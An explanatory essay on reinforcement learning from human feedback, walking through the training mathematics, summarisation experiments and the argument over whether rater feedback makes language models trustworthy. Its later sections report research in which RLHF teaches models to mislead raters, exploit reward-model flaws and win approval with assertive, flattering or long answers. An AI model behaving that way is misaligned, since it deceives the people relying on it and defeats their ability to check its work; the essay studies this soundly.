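# Human feedback training and trustworthy behaviour: the gap between a language model's training loss and what people find useful

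## How feedback training works and what trustworthy behaviour means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgements of the models' answers. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then ask people to compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind those people preferred. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

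Supporters of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) argue that it makes language models more trustworthy as well as more convenient. The text-prediction loss does not directly measure whether an answer is useful, true or safe, and supporters think human judgement can supply what is missing. Critics reply that people also misjudge answers and may like answers they cannot rely on. To weigh these claims, we need to know what each stage of training optimises and define trustworthy behaviour in a way that does not assume either side is right.

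### From predicting text to imitating good answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) explains that the model works with tokens, which are chunks of words. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer.

In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. Training minimises the likelihood loss:

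loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the earlier tokens. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. A model achieves a low loss by putting high probability on whatever people wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but they do not want the model to assert it half the time.

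A language model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, fragments of web metadata and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

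Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in turning a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. People write or choose example answers, and developers train the model further on them with the same likelihood loss as in pretraining, now applied to the answer given the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built from the pretrained model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors, and the resulting example answers covered about 13,000 prompts.

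Supervised fine-tuning leaves the loss unchanged, so it still scores the model token by token on how closely it matches one particular written answer. As a result, the version of the model with the best loss can differ from the one people rate highest. When the InstructGPT team fine-tuned its model, the model began to overfit after one pass through the examples, meaning that its loss on examples outside the training set stopped improving. Further passes still produced answers that people rated higher, and the team trained for 16 passes.

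### From comparisons to a score

In RLHF, people judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better instead of writing an example answer. These people, called raters, are paid and work under instructions, unlike users, who may press a thumbs-up button in a product. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so Ouyang and colleagues warn that a rater may have misread what the user wanted.

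To collect comparisons quickly, the team had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen. Every answer in the set may be wrong, which matters a good deal for trust.

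Corrections, in which a rater edits an answer or writes down what is wrong with it, give more information per judgement. An edited answer can be used as a new example for supervised fine-tuning or as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original. Lambert lists written feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail because it complicates data collection, so most of the evidence on RLHF concerns comparisons.

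Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by exchanging the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, for one that outputs a score. A standard formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to preferences:

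P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 point gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For each comparison in the data, training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss in an early study of summaries, and the InstructGPT team later adopted it. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

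The reward-model loss has the same logarithmic form as the likelihood loss. Both losses fall when a model gives higher probability to something people did, whether that was writing a text (in pretraining) or picking an answer (in reward-model training). RLHF thus replaces one prediction target with another, and its value depends on how much better the second target reflects what people need.

### Training on the score, and how far it moves the model

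In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Raters don't look at these answers, and the InstructGPT team used about 31,000 prompts at this stage without any human labels. Lambert notes in his textbook that the training signal now applies to the whole answer and, unlike an example answer, also indicates which answers to avoid.

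The score alone would make a poor target, because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality that developers fitted to a limited set of answers. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the model as it stood before RLHF:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and p_old is the probability that the model assigned to the answer before RLHF. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The whole term is called the KL penalty, and β is its weight. A smaller β penalises departures from the old model less, which means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep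 its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT team also mixed some ordinary text prediction back into training, because RLHF had lowered the model's performance on several public language tests.

If this training worked perfectly, one can say exactly where it would end:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the full proof, which takes a few lines. The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. This equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution above. The first term does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the new model equals that distribution.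 In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the result as an update of beliefs, in which the old model is the prior, the score supplies the evidence, and the new model is the posterior.

For example, when asked a question it cannot answer, a model might fabricate an answer 80% of the time before RLHF and say "I am not sure" 20% of the time. Raters prefer the admission, and the reward model scores it 2 points higher. With the fabrication's score set to 0 and β set to 1, the formula gives the fabrication a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and the admission a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives probabilities of about 35% for the fabrication and 65% for the admission.

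Training stops there, even though the admission still has the higher score, because both answers are worth the same after the penalty and a further shift would gain nothing. The admission has risen from 20% to 65%, so its penalty is log(0.65/0.2), or about 1.18, which leaves 0.82 of its 2 points. The fabrication has become rarer, so its penalty is negative, and it ends at 0.82 as well. The admission would reach 93% with β at 0.5, but only 40% with β at 2.

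The example also shows how much the trained model depends on the old one. A 2-point gap means that the reward model predicts 88% of comparisons will favour the admission, yet the trained model still fabricates about one time in three because the old model fabricated so often. The effect is larger for rare answers. With β at 1, an answer that the old model gives once in a million times needs a reward about 14 points higher to become as likely as an answer that it gives nearly always, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This is one reason developers do supervised fine-tuning before feedback training. Real training only approximates the formula, because it works from a limited sample of answers and adjusts a network that may not be able to represent the ideal result.

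Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to show that the score gap between two answers equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the model giving one answer rather than the other. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses this expression in the comparison loss in place of the reward model's scores, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

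### What place human comparisons still have in 2026

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the interest in post-training. Lambert's textbook now describes RLHF as one part of it, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last method, a program rather than a human rater checks the result, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

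AI systems have also taken over much of the work that people used to do. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, but that the picture is mixed for comparisons. He estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, and he reports that academic studies find the two perform comparably. Leading companies nonetheless treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb among practitioners that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased.

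An AI judge needs instructions, often in a written specification. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gives a model two answers and a set of written principles, and the model picks the answer that better fits the principles. More recent methods add rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. An AI judge scores each answer against these criteria.

Lambert states that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. This is one well-placed observer's account, and the details could differ between companies. The mathematics of the previous pages applies to either kind of judge. When an AI system does the comparing, developers can keep the reward model and the KL penalty as they are, but the score then predicts the AI system's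 judgement instead of a person's.

### Trustworthy behaviour, approval and trust

By the best-known standard, post-training should produce an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out this standard in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses suitable uncertainty and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell, Bai and colleagues concede that all of these criteria are somewhat subjective and that they can conflict, as when someone asks for help building a bomb to use on others.

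Trustworthy behaviour partly overlaps with this standard. It means that a model tells the truth, signals its uncertainty, avoids harm and keeps to what people authorised it to do, even when nobody checks. The definition leaves out helpfulness because a model that replied "I am not sure" to every question would tell no falsehoods but would be useless. Usefulness therefore needs a separate measure. In the InstructGPT work that measure was rater preference itself, and counting it as evidence of trustworthiness would assume the conclusion.

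Each part of the definition can be tested in some way, though not equally well. For truth, researchers can compare a model's statements with known facts. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often a model made things up when it should have relied on a text it was given, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They called this truthfulness rather than honesty, because measuring honesty would require comparing what a model states with what it "believes", and they saw no way to determine what it believes.

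Calibration measures how well a model expresses uncertainty by comparing how confident it is with how often it is right. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that claims 80% confidence, which should be correct 80% of the time. Harm is harder to measure. The InstructGPT team first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The team then asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

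Researchers can test whether a model keeps to its authorisation by setting it a task with stated limits and recording whether it crosses them. Askell and colleagues considered a related fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. Behaviour where nobody checks is the hardest to test, because a test is itself a check. Researchers can vary how closely a situation resembles those that raters judged, or remove the signs that anyone is watching, and see whether the behaviour holds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this limit of their early work at Anthropic. They had focused on average behaviour, and they worried that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface".

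Approval is the extent to which raters or users judge an answer good, whether or not it is. RLHF optimises predicted approval, and its formula works the same way when the raters are mistaken. Suppose the fabricated answer in the earlier example had sounded more convincing and earned the 2-point lead. With β at 1, its share would have risen from 80% to about 97%. How often raters make that kind of mistake has to be measured. Instructions can bring approval and trustworthiness closer together, but whoever writes them has to decide which criteria come first. The InstructGPT raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", as the team explained.

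Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, rather than a property of the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) start from a sociological definition in which one party trusts another if it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. They argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to a particular contract, which should be stated openly. The contract need not require the system to always be right. They describe a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors fall on recognisable kinds of case, so a user who can see the pattern knows when to rely on it. A language model that signals its uncertainty well also helps users know when to rely on it.

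Trust in a system is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A person can therefore be right to rely on a system even when their trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which need not be warranted. For example, a user might believe a chatbot's medical advice because it is fluent and kind. If the advice happens to be sound, the trust does no harm in that case. But if the next version of the model were less accurate and equally fluent, the user would trust it just as much and have no way of noticing the change.

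## The case that feedback corrects what the loss gets wrong

The supporters' argument, that human judgement supplies what the likelihood loss misses, has four premises:

1. The likelihood loss misses differences between answers that people care about.
2. Comparisons and corrections carry information about those differences.
3. Training can transfer that information to the model, including for prompts and answers that no rater saw.
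4. What people prefer on reflection lies close to what makes a model trustworthy.

If all four premises hold, feedback training brings a model closer to trustworthy behaviour. The first three support only the weaker conclusion that feedback produces answers people like better. A critic can accept that and still deny that the answers deserve more trust. Premise 4 concerns what raters would prefer "on reflection", after checking the facts and thinking about the consequences, but in practice raters work quickly with the information in front of them.

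### Three ways the likelihood loss misses quality

Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, gave three causes for the mismatch between the likelihood loss and good answers. One is that the loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose the example answer reads "The recommended dose is 5 mg". One model gives probability 1 to every word except "recommended", where it splits its probability evenly between that word and "suggested". A second model gives probability 1 to everything except the dose, where it splits its probability evenly between 5 and 50. Both have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, but half of the second model's answers would recommend ten times the right dose.

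Training can lower the loss while making a model more dangerous. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the right token at each of three positions, where two are harmless word choices and the third is a dose. Its total loss is 2.08. If further training makes it certain of both word choices but cuts the probability of the right dose to 25%, the loss falls to 1.39, even though the model now gets the dose wrong three times out of four instead of half the time.

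This problem arises because models are imperfect. A model that matched its human writers exactly would write "50 mg" only as often as they did. The second cause, low-quality examples, would affect even a perfect imitator, because it would reproduce the bad examples along with the good. Stiennon and colleagues found a clear case in a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which uses the sites' "highlights" as example summaries. Their raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Some of that difference came from length, but the team estimated that the opening sentences would still have scored 5.68 at the same length as the highlights.

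The team then examined a sample of 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights, and in 10 of those 20, the highlights contained information that was not in the article. Supervised fine-tuning on such examples teaches a model to add details it has no source for.

The third cause is that errors compound. In use, the model continues its own text rather than human text, so an early error gives it a context unlike those in its training data and makes further errors more likely. As a rough illustration, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token would complete a 48-token summary without error about 62% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The likelihood loss doesn't measure this effect, because it always scores the next token after human text. RLHF scores the model's own complete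 answers, so Stiennon and colleagues expected feedback to be particularly useful for long texts.

### The summarisation experiment

To test whether feedback could do better, Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens by the person who wrote the post. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons and used RLHF to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

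An earlier project had produced summaries that raters liked but researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. In a check on summaries from one of the supervised models, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

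Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The larger feedback model did better still. All the models generated text by taking the most probable token at each step, the setting that worked best, so poor sampling doesn't explain the supervised models' weaker results.

Length explains some of the difference. The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and how the lengths compared, then set the length difference to zero. With that correction, the rate at which raters preferred the feedback models' summaries to the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. At that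 size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

Raters also scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all three, but they gained most in coverage and less in accuracy, the measure closest to trustworthiness. The larger feedback model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors.

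For the third premise to hold, the improvement must extend to cases that no rater judged, and researchers tested this on news articles. Without any further training, the larger feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The supervised model of the same size, also trained only on Reddit, scored 4.41. A third model of that size, fine-tuned on news summaries, scored 5.40, with summaries about 70% longer. The reward model also transferred to news, agreeing with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries, while raters agreed with each other on 66.9%. But raters look for similar things in Reddit and news summaries, so this test was fairly close to the training data.

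The same study also tested the first premise directly, that is, whether likelihood can pick out the better of two summaries. The researchers took pairs of summaries from the same model and checked how often various measures agreed with a rater about which was better. One measure was the log probability that a supervised model gave each summary, which is the likelihood loss with the sign reversed. Another was ROUGE, a long-standing automatic score that counts the words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Random choice would agree with a rater half the time.

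| Agreement with a rater | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Log probability (6.7B supervised model) | 62% | 54% | 47% |

Pairs of summaries from the feedback model were harder to judge, and even raters agreed with each other less about them. The reward model still predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater did, but ROUGE and log probability fell to about chance. Taking log probabilities from a larger supervised model did not reliably help, so a model that was better at predicting text was not reliably a better judge of summaries.

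Length makes the result for log probability look somewhat worse than it is. Every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so log probability was higher for the shorter summary in 70% to 74% of pairs, while raters slightly preferred the longer one. Length is less able to explain the decline across the columns, because the bias towards short summaries was about the same in each.

ROUGE also did badly as a target. The researchers drew many summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. Both methods eventually stopped improving the summaries as judged by raters, but the gains from ROUGE ended considerably sooner and at a much lower level of quality.

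### What the same money might have bought

The experiment lacks a fair comparison with a supervised model trained on summaries that skilled people wrote at equal expense. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of raters' time on the feedback models, while the supervised models imitated summaries written by Reddit users. The team acknowledged this and said that it could not afford to collect the skilled summaries. The 61% and 43% therefore combine the effects of a better training signal and better human work, and the study cannot separate them.

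Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, came closer to a fair comparison. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, one rater compared two summaries, wrote feedback on a third, and wrote an ideal summary. People preferred the raters' summaries to those written by the Reddit authors 72% of the time, which suggests that Stiennon and colleagues' supervised models had been imitating fairly weak examples.

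The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 5,000 ideal summaries. Evaluators preferred its output to human-written summaries 28.9% of the time. They also trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons and used it to choose the best of 64 summaries from an existing OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. This worked better than every form of fine-tuning they tried, at every amount of data. Writing an ideal summary presumably takes longer than making a comparison, so using equal numbers of each gave fine-tuning on summaries the advantage, if anything.

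However, choosing among 64 summaries takes far more computation per answer, and the two methods also started from different models, because OpenAI did not allow outsiders to fine-tune the one that followed instructions. That model won only 22.5% of the time on its own, so starting from it does not seem to explain the result. The evidence favours comparisons over imitation, but it comes from one summarisation task and does not compare RLHF itself with imitation using the same amount of computation.

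### Imitation can teach a model to guess

Even excellent examples might have a drawback that feedback avoids. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk called "RL and Truthfulness". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Schulman divided models' false statements into two kinds. In the first, a model continues a pattern when it should express doubt, question a false premise or abandon an earlier mistake. In the second, it guesses wrong.

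In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg restated Schulman's argument in more detail. The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining, such as what commonly causes flu. It does not apply to requests for fiction, or to tasks like summarising, where the facts are in the prompt.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a question and its correct answer. If the model already has the fact, training strengthens the link between the question and that fact, which is what the developer wants. If it doesn't, training still pushes it to produce the answer. It may memorise that one fact, which does little harm or good. Or it may learn to give specific, confident replies to questions of this kind whether or not it has the information. It will then make up replies to other questions.

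Adding examples that answer "I don't know" does not solve the problem, because the person writing them cannot see what the model knows. If the model could have answered the question, the example teaches it to withhold knowledge. Goldberg pointed out that developers who train their models to copy ChatGPT's answers face the same problem, since their models will have learned different facts from ChatGPT.

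With feedback, the model gives its own answer and then receives a score, so nobody needs to know in advance what it knows. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for admitting ignorance and a strongly negative one for an error. For example, let a correct answer earn 1, an admission 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that has probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays only if

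p > c / (1 + c)

When the penalty c for a wrong answer is 3, the model does best to answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. When c is 0, a wrong answer scores no worse than admitting ignorance, so the model does best to always guess. Reinforcement learning with suitable scores can therefore teach a model to use its own uncertainty, which people who write example answers cannot see.

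Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong, because the argument assumes that whoever assigns the scores can recognise wrong answers. If convincing fabrications score best, the same training encourages guessing. RLHF also cannot raise the probability of an answer that the model never gives, so Goldberg proposed some supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers first, but warned that a model might then learn to give them too often.

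One reader of Goldberg's post also asked why the argument should apply when training adjusts the whole network, since the new examples might then teach the model the missing facts, much as pretraining does. That depends on whether a model picks up a habit of guessing faster than it picks up the facts, which reasoning alone cannot settle. Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT evaluation, the supervised model made things up less often than the one trained with RLHF. But that evaluation counted made-up information in tasks where the model had a text to work from, and Schulman's argument concerns questions where it doesn't. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on questions it could already answer and another on questions it could not, then compare how often each invented answers to new questions.

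### Checking may be easier than producing

A second explanation builds on the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. Anyone can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Recognising good answers might also be easier than producing them for a neural network that learns from a limited amount of data.

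*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why it usually helps to train a reward model. Developers can train a language model directly on comparisons, for instance with direct preference optimisation, or they can first train a reward model on the same comparisons and use it to score new answers. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model cannot add any information about what people prefer. The paper proves that in an idealised setting the two methods produce the same language model. A language model's probabilities define a score for every answer, so if the reward model can represent the same set of scoring functions, the best fit to the comparisons is the same with either method.

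In the researchers' experiments on the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the route that used a reward model. Both routes had the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. In the preferred route, the reward model ranked 25 new summaries per post, and the language model then trained on the top and bottom ones. That route led by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the number of comparisons.

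Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a network needs less data to learn a simple rule for judging text than a complicated one for writing it. Once the network has learned the judging rule, reinforcement learning only has to search for ways of writing that would score highly under it. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summary about as well as a full-sized one, so judging summaries does not seem to need a large network.

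They also tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing, so the advantage should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In another, the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE, which scores overlap with a human summary. Judging by ROUGE requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

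Both results fit the explanation, but the first may have occurred because two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve them. The ROUGE test is more convincing because another round of direct training raised the score slightly, which shows that the model could still improve. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They ran the tests themselves, all on summaries, and both methods they compared learned from human or simulated preferences. The experiments support the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing, but they don't measure how much better feedback works than imitating good examples.

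The ROUGE result also suggests a limit that matters for trust, which is that checking a factual answer may be little easier than producing one. A judge needs the fact, or some way to look it up, to tell whether the answer is right, and a model that had the fact could have stated it. Schulman had factual questions in mind, but his argument doesn't depend on checking being easier, because the model doesn't need to learn new facts from the scores, only when to stop guessing.

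### Learning from corrections

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. Two answers to a medical question may differ in tone, length, order and dose, and it takes many comparisons to determine which of these differences mattered. A correction can identify the mistake directly. If a rater changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" and leaves everything else alone, the original and edited answers form a comparison in which only the dose differs. The reward model cannot lower its loss on this pair by favouring a friendlier tone or a longer answer, because tone and length are the same in both.

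Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then tested whether a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons would score the edited versions higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time. Separate raters, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. (An appendix gives these figures as 83.7% and 85.6%.) When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

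The reward model had thus learned from comparisons to detect small changes in meaning, including the kind that can have little effect on the likelihood loss. In one case, the edit changed a summary from saying that the writer did not like a girl to saying that he still did. The score rose by 0.64, and the formula that links scores to preferences converts this to about 65% of raters who would choose the corrected version. The score moved in the right direction, but 65% is a mild preference given that the original summary reversed the writer's feelings.

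The reward model also had a bias towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice, a smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. Many posts in the training data asked for advice, so the phrase probably tended to appear in good summaries of those posts.

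Scheurer and colleagues used written feedback to train GPT-3 to summarise. Raters described the most important shortcoming of each summary in their own words. A language model then wrote five revisions based on that feedback, and the researchers prompted the same model to select the revision that best took it into account. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions with the ordinary likelihood loss, so human judgement affects training through the choice of text to imitate.

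With 5,000 examples, evaluators preferred the summaries from the model trained on revisions to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for the model trained on the raters' ideal summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance, though the revisions also gave better results with less training data. The model trained on revisions did at least as well even though evaluators had rated the human summaries higher than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 already assigned the revisions a higher probability than the human summaries, and suggested that it could therefore imitate them more closely. This resembles Schulman's point that a model may learn the wrong thing from examples beyond its abilities, although he was discussing a different kind of task.

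It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the feedback. When the model was told to improve a summary but given no feedback, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and choosing among five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The selected revisions fixed the shortcoming the rater had named in 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for revisions without feedback. The model therefore often failed to fix a problem even when given a plain description of it. Scheurer and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation, and in a simpler test, where the model had to remove certain words from a sentence, only the largest could use feedback to any useful extent. Stronger models should follow feedback more reliably.

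Corrections and comparisons also seem to teach different things. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, evaluators preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of the time. This figure comes from a separate evaluation that compared different summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied corrections more directly to trustworthiness. They worked with models that describe images and often mention things that are not there. Human annotators corrected the descriptions in detail, and the researchers trained a model on those corrections. They report that it was more trustworthy than earlier models, especially in long responses, and remained helpful. Trustworthiness here means freedom from invented content, which is one part of the broader definition. Image descriptions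 suit the method well because an annotator can compare each claim with the picture.

### From preference to trustworthiness

The fourth premise is somewhat intuitive. People do not usually want to be deceived, and they think less of an answer when they find out it was made up. If raters had unlimited time and information, their approval would presumably follow accuracy much more closely than it does in practice.

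Stiennon and colleagues' records give a small indication of how reflection affects people's judgements. When two researchers judged the same pair of summaries, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have revealed errors that one of them had missed, or made them conform. Taking the majority view of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one judgement per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible.

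Even careful raters may weigh accuracy differently from someone who has to rely on the answer. The instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. The researchers published one comparison chosen to show the conflict between these qualities. A bride-to-be had written that she was afraid of offending her future mother-in-law, and of crying while trying on wedding dresses because her mother had left when she was a child. One summary stated that she was having doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she had not written. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of her situation. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one.

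Those raters could check every claim against the full post in a minute or two. Stiennon and colleagues said that inaccurate summaries were easy to notice and had fairly minor consequences, and they expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot. A rater who reads an answer about drug doses usually has no source text to check it against.

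## The case that feedback moves the error from the loss to the rater

Critics who hold this view accept that raters notice things the likelihood loss misses, but deny that feedback closes the gap between what training optimises and what people want. They argue that it replaces one gap with two, because a hurried rater can approve an answer that isn't good, and the reward model can mispredict what the rater would approve.

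### Correctness, approval and score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) name the three quantities separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Determining it usually takes experts, often several, with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. R_human is the judgement developers collect in practice, typically from one person with limited time. R_train is the reward that training optimises, usually a reward model's prediction of R_human.

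Human ratings reflect the weaknesses of the people who give them, and so does the reward used in training. Overloaded raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model fitted to their choices learns to score those qualities highly, and it also makes mistakes of its own.

When a language model exploits a flaw that only the reward model has, people can usually see the result. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser trained on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, that wrote barely readable summaries. But if the reward model learned its flaw from the raters, an answer that exploits the flaw may fool the raters too. Approval could then rise while correctness does not improve. Wen and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment that other researchers have since re-examined. Wen and colleagues expected misleading people to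 be harder for a model to learn, because training exposes it to the training reward (R_train) and never directly to human judgement (R_human).

### What a comparison leaves out

The supporters complained that the likelihood loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. The same complaint applies to the reward model, which learns by giving high probability to the raters' choices. Its loss counts each comparison once, regardless of how much the choice matters.

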